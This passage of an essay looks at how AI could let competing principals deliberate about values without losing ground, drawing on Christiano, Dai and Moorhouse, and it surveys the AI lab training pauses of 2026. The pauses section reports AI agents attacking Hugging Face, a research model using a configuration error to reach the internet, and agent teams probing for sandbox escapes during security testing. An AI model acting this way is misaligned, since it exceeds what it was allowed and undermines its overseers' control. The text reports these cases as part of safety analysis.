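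One remedy would be for everyone to stop competing until they have worked out what they want. Christiano calls this a tall order, because a real halt would have to include any economic development that could give someone an advantage later. He proposes that Alice and Bob keep competing but try to stop the competition from affecting their conclusions. Without AI, they could do this only by competing first and deliberating later, by which time years of competition would have changed them. With AI that does what they want, each can leave it to earn money, keep them safe and gather flexible influence. Eventually Alice and Bob would contribute so little to the competition that they could spend all their time deliberating.

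In the earlier model, decoupling raises p, the fraction of its usual pace that a principal keeps while it thinks. Ten years of thought use up 1.2 months of lead at a p of 0.99, six months at 0.95, and a year at 0.9. A principal can therefore think for a very long time if its AI rarely has to wait for the principal.

The proposal depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, since the AI has to compete about as well as any rival. It also does little for the company board, because releasing the system is itself a competitive move that the AI can't make until the directors have decided. Decoupling works best for questions about how to use influence after getting it.

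### Where competition still reaches the deliberators

Christiano worries most about persuasion. People who deliberate need to talk to others to settle conflicts, hear arguments from those who believe them, and stay sane. But when Alice talks to Bob, he can leave out facts or play on her fears. Each then has a motive to become smarter first, and may hand decisions to an AI they don't trust to keep up. One reader added that if Alice's AI does whatever she intends, her rivals can attack her intentions instead of her AI.

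Alice and Bob could deliberate separately for a long time, but then they would learn nothing from each other, and either might turn hostile before they met again. They could also agree early on not to manipulate each other. Dai replied that a sane civilisation would already have many people studying how to define manipulation and enforce such agreements, but that almost nobody was. Christiano expects this part to be messy and doubts that full separation is possible.

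The balance of power can also shift while people are talking, which is how Alice and Bob lost their chance to bargain in the earlier example. Christiano suggests that they could avoid looking at the result of the competition until they have agreed. Or they could promise to divide resources later according to an accurate prediction of what they would have agreed to without knowing the result. He considers both ideas rather weird. The second is also vulnerable to manipulation, because the winner would probably control the AI that makes the prediction.

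The AI may also need answers during the contest. Suppose a potential ally asks a government's AI to promise that digital minds will have legal rights. The government may have begun deliberating partly to decide that question. Its AI must either lose the ally or interrupt the people doing the deliberating. The reader who warned about attacks on Alice's intentions also expected such cases to multiply, because competitors gain by doing things their opponents never imagined, and thought they would soon overwhelm the human operators.

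If the AI must pause for three days a month to wait for answers, p is 0.9, and a ten-year deliberation uses up a year of lead. Standing instructions, such as a list of promises the AI may never make, would reduce the waiting, but the government would lose some deals.

### A fast bargain and a slow reflection

Lukas Finnveden asked how the proposal would fare in a race for space, where efficient competitors would launch as early as possible and some ships would soon be too far apart ever to communicate. Christiano answered that there would be a vast amount of time to think before anyone left the solar system. Finnveden agreed that this was true for thinking at computer speed, but pointed out that a process relying on biological humans might be far from finished when the first ships were ready.

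Christiano agreed that this kind of deliberation would have to happen late. He had been imagining ten years or more of it, perhaps up to a generation, and conceded that this "might just not be realistic". His best single guess, which he still didn't think was very likely, was that many people would spend years or decades on Earth deciding what to do with their resources. Agreements "reached at high speed" beforehand would keep them from taking a huge competitive loss by moving slowly.

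Under this proposal, the parties use AI to negotiate their shares quickly, then take their time deciding what to use them for. To agree on shares, each side only has to know that it prefers a secure share to a gamble. AI can search for acceptable terms, draft them and help check compliance. Suppose the negotiation would take two months unaided, and AI makes 80% of the work (f = 0.8) fifty times faster. It would then take about thirteen days, and the parties could reflect for ten years without losing their shares. If they instead used AI to shorten the ten years of reflection, with f = 0.55, they would still need four and a half years of human time.

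Thirteen days is optimistic for a treaty, since legislatures and allies would also want a say. Christiano warns that a precise agreement made in a hurry may take people far from the process they would have preferred, so he suggests a minimal agreement.

### Deals made before people are ready

In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse works out what an early bargain could be worth. In his example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, or enough power to take almost everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser one. He assumes both care about orders of magnitude, so going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 10,000. Each side would then prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 units to the gamble. Guaranteeing both sides that much takes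 only about 200 units, so the gain from a deal is the remaining 98% of the total.

That gain shrinks as one side becomes more likely to win. It is 60% of the total when one side has a 90% chance of winning, 37% at 95% and 9% at 99%. The stronger side would refuse an even split if its chance of winning were above about 92%.

Waiting reduces the gain on average even when the odds are already uneven. At an 80% chance, the formula gives a gain of 84%. If news is equally likely to move the chance to 70% or 90%, the gain becomes 94% or 60%, an average of 77%.

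The best moment for a deal is therefore before anyone has had much time to reflect, and Moorhouse mainly worries that people would make enormous decisions before they are wise enough. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were unfamiliar with share markets and struggling with very high inflation, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. A government could make the same mistake by bargaining away resources whose value it would have understood after ten years of thought.

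Such a deal would also be hard to enforce, because no higher authority can make a great power keep its word, and sanctions hardly matter to a country about to dominate the others. The two sides could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small breaches, or build AI systems that enforce the terms even against their makers. But these methods would be untested, and a country might be able to develop the decisive technology in secret. Moorhouse is unsure whether such a deal is possible, though more hopeful than not.

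He ends up favouring some early deals, with safeguards. The parties could agree to let a future AI model void a deal that was clearly a mistake given what they knew when they made it. A deal could also expire after a fixed period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know what Antarctic resources would be worth to them, and this provision may have made the treaty possible. The drawback is that both sides may race to become stronger before they renegotiate.

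Moorhouse also suggests a cap on how much of their future resources individuals can commit early, perhaps 10%. A similar limit might work well for great powers. If, in his example, they share only 10% of the resources equally and the winner takes the rest, the loser has 500 units instead of one. By Moorhouse's measure, each side would value this deal as much as a guaranteed 2,200 units, compared with 100 for no deal and 5,000 for an equal split of everything. A small, hasty deal could therefore secure much of the benefit. This depends on the assumption about orders of magnitude, and a power that just wants as much as possible would gain nothing from the deal.

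In *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a forum discussion of the paper, one participant proposes that the two countries jointly build a "consensus" superintelligence aligned to "the good". The countries would have to settle far more in advance, including how to work out what is good, so they would lose the main advantage of a fast bargain.

### Whether deliberation needs competition

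Christiano worries about communities sheltered from competition because a bargain that protects slow thinkers also protects people with mistaken views. In open competition, people with such views tend to lose influence to people with better ones, but a secure share lets them keep it.

Dai suspects that competition has been mainly responsible for keeping standards of reasoning sound. He argues that today's standards came largely from the European Enlightenment and spread because its followers conquered others or because societies adopted them to avoid conquest and raise living standards. Without that pressure, standards might drift as fashions do, since people partly choose beliefs to signal loyalty or intelligence. He thinks we could "easily" lose more than 50% of the future's potential value to bad deliberation.

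Christiano guesses that easy failures, which the wisest people alive could avoid, would lose 10% of the potential value, and that hard ones would lose another 10%. Competition might halve the easy losses but would do little about most of the hard ones, so by his figures, giving up competitive discipline would lose about 5% of the potential value. Dai expects a larger total loss but doesn't estimate how much of it competition would prevent.

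Dai and Christiano were both guessing at the percentages, and they disagree mainly about whether people recover from bad ideas. Dai described acquaintances who had become unshakeably certain that a US election was stolen, and local debates in which people judged arguments by the speaker's race and sex. Christiano saw little evidence that such backsliding becomes permanent, and thought that violence and insecure property are essential to many of the scenarios where it spreads. Dai's examples show that standards can slip within a few years, but they cover too short a period to show whether standards recover.

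Christiano attributes most of his first 10% to people's ability to lock in a poor view, and he would restrict some kinds of binding commitment that AI makes possible. Dai similarly fears that people will fall for bad ideas and then ask their AI to make those ideas permanent. This is a strong reason for a fast agreement to settle who owns which resources but leave their use open, which is one of the safeguards Moorhouse mentions. Christiano adds that people whose share is secure should look for choices that would have made them lose in open competition, and ask whether they still endorse those choices.

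### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have recently slowed their own work several times, which gives some evidence of how principals behave under pressure.

| Pause | Length | Purpose | Use of AI | Known cost | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Two weeks | Secure and monitor research systems | Models test the defences | Delays, with no overall figure | Over |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | Close routes to the internet | Agents try to escape | No figure | Training since 1 October |
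| Anthropic, from November | At least six weeks | Improve security and alignment | Mainly staff moves reported | Partly offset by smaller research | Delay continues until at least January |

In July OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

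OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides the best available measurement of the effects of such restrictions. On 7 August the company tightened the rules for a new model, Astra, because it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips working on Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%. The number working on other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. Work on Astra-class models therefore slowed much more than research overall, although work on weaker models probably does less to keep a company ahead. The new monitoring also continues after a pause ends, and it uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

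OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that teams of AI agents then tried to break out of the company's restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. AI can speed up this kind of work because an escape attempt either works or fails, but people still have to check the fixes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found separate flaws earlier in the year and had not verified OpenAI's fixes for them.

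Anthropic's delay is the longest. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company won't begin pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if security was still not good enough. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Smaller-scale research continues and will recover some of the lost time.

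According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If rivals double their capability every four months, they would gain about 6% on a company that stopped completely for 11 days, 8% in two weeks and 27% in six weeks. The real losses are probably smaller, because each company kept some research going. Google has released four new models since mid-October, but it must have done most of the work on them earlier, so they are weak evidence of what Anthropic lost by waiting.

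Amodei has also called for "an extra year or two". At the same rate, rivals who kept going would gain a factor of 8 in one year and 64 in two, so no company could take that long alone. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so even a joint American pause would probably use up the whole lead.

Companies have found it easier to agree on slowing down than to do it together. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI had paused, while Anthropic said its safeguards made pausing its most capable models unnecessary. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that a month later, the four biggest American AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span. But a joint slowdown might count as an illegal cartel, and UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese version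 of its article, reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether one would be lawful.

Amodei therefore wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model that advances the frontier to help build later ones. Anthropic already waits 14 days, except in safety work. The government's 2.6-month pause would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Rivals could still compete in other ways, but AI would speed up their research less while they waited. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the plan puts great trust in a regulator and that the largest companies would end up writing the rules.

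All three pauses were for safety repairs. The companies had flaws to find and tests to pass, but directors who are reconsidering what they owe to strangers have no test for when to stop, so the pauses are weak evidence about how far AI can shorten reflection on values. OpenAI's figures for its own researchers aren't encouraging on this point. By August, the research organisation was getting 3.1 days of work from agents for every day of human work, but very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

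### Deciding provisionally

A principal can also act before it has finished deliberating, if it can undo the action. The board could release its system to fifty customers for ten weeks, on the company's own servers, with permission that lapses unless the directors renew it. The directors would then have the ten weeks they originally wanted to deliberate. With a one-month lead, this works if the limited release preserves at least 57% of the company's usual pace. Six months of deliberation would require preserving about 83%.

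The automatic end matters because customers come to depend on a product, and the board may then never vote to withdraw it. If permission lapses automatically, the directors have to justify continuing.

A decision is reversible only if someone notices the problem in time and has the power to act. Under OpenAI's monitoring rules, staff have 30 minutes after a top-priority alert arrives to show that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they should pause the activity. The board could similarly decide in advance which events would end the trial and who can end it without a meeting.

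Some steps can't be tried and then reversed. A company can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and withdrawing a product doesn't undo an attack it has already made possible. Holding back can also be irreversible, if a rival gains a permanent advantage in the meantime.

### What to try first

A principal whose human deliberation takes longer than its lead could work through its options in this order, starting with those it can carry out alone and reverse later:

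1. Settle only what cannot wait, and choose the most easily reversed option that keeps most of the lead. This needs nobody else's consent, and the principal learns from the result.
2. Let AI and staff continue all the work that doesn't depend on the open question, within written limits on what they may promise or risk.
3. Seek a quick agreement with the closest rivals, such as a shared waiting period or a small guaranteed share for each side. The principal should begin while the odds are still fairly even, add an expiry date, and leave out any terms about how to use the resources. Companies would need legal permission first.
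4. If rivals refuse and the loss would be gradual, pause anyway. A company that becomes a close second can recover more easily than one that has released a dangerous system.
5. If the step is irreversible, the deadline is real and losing would be permanent, delegate more of the reflection to AI. The directors should record which moral assumptions they accepted on trust, and examine them as soon as they have time.
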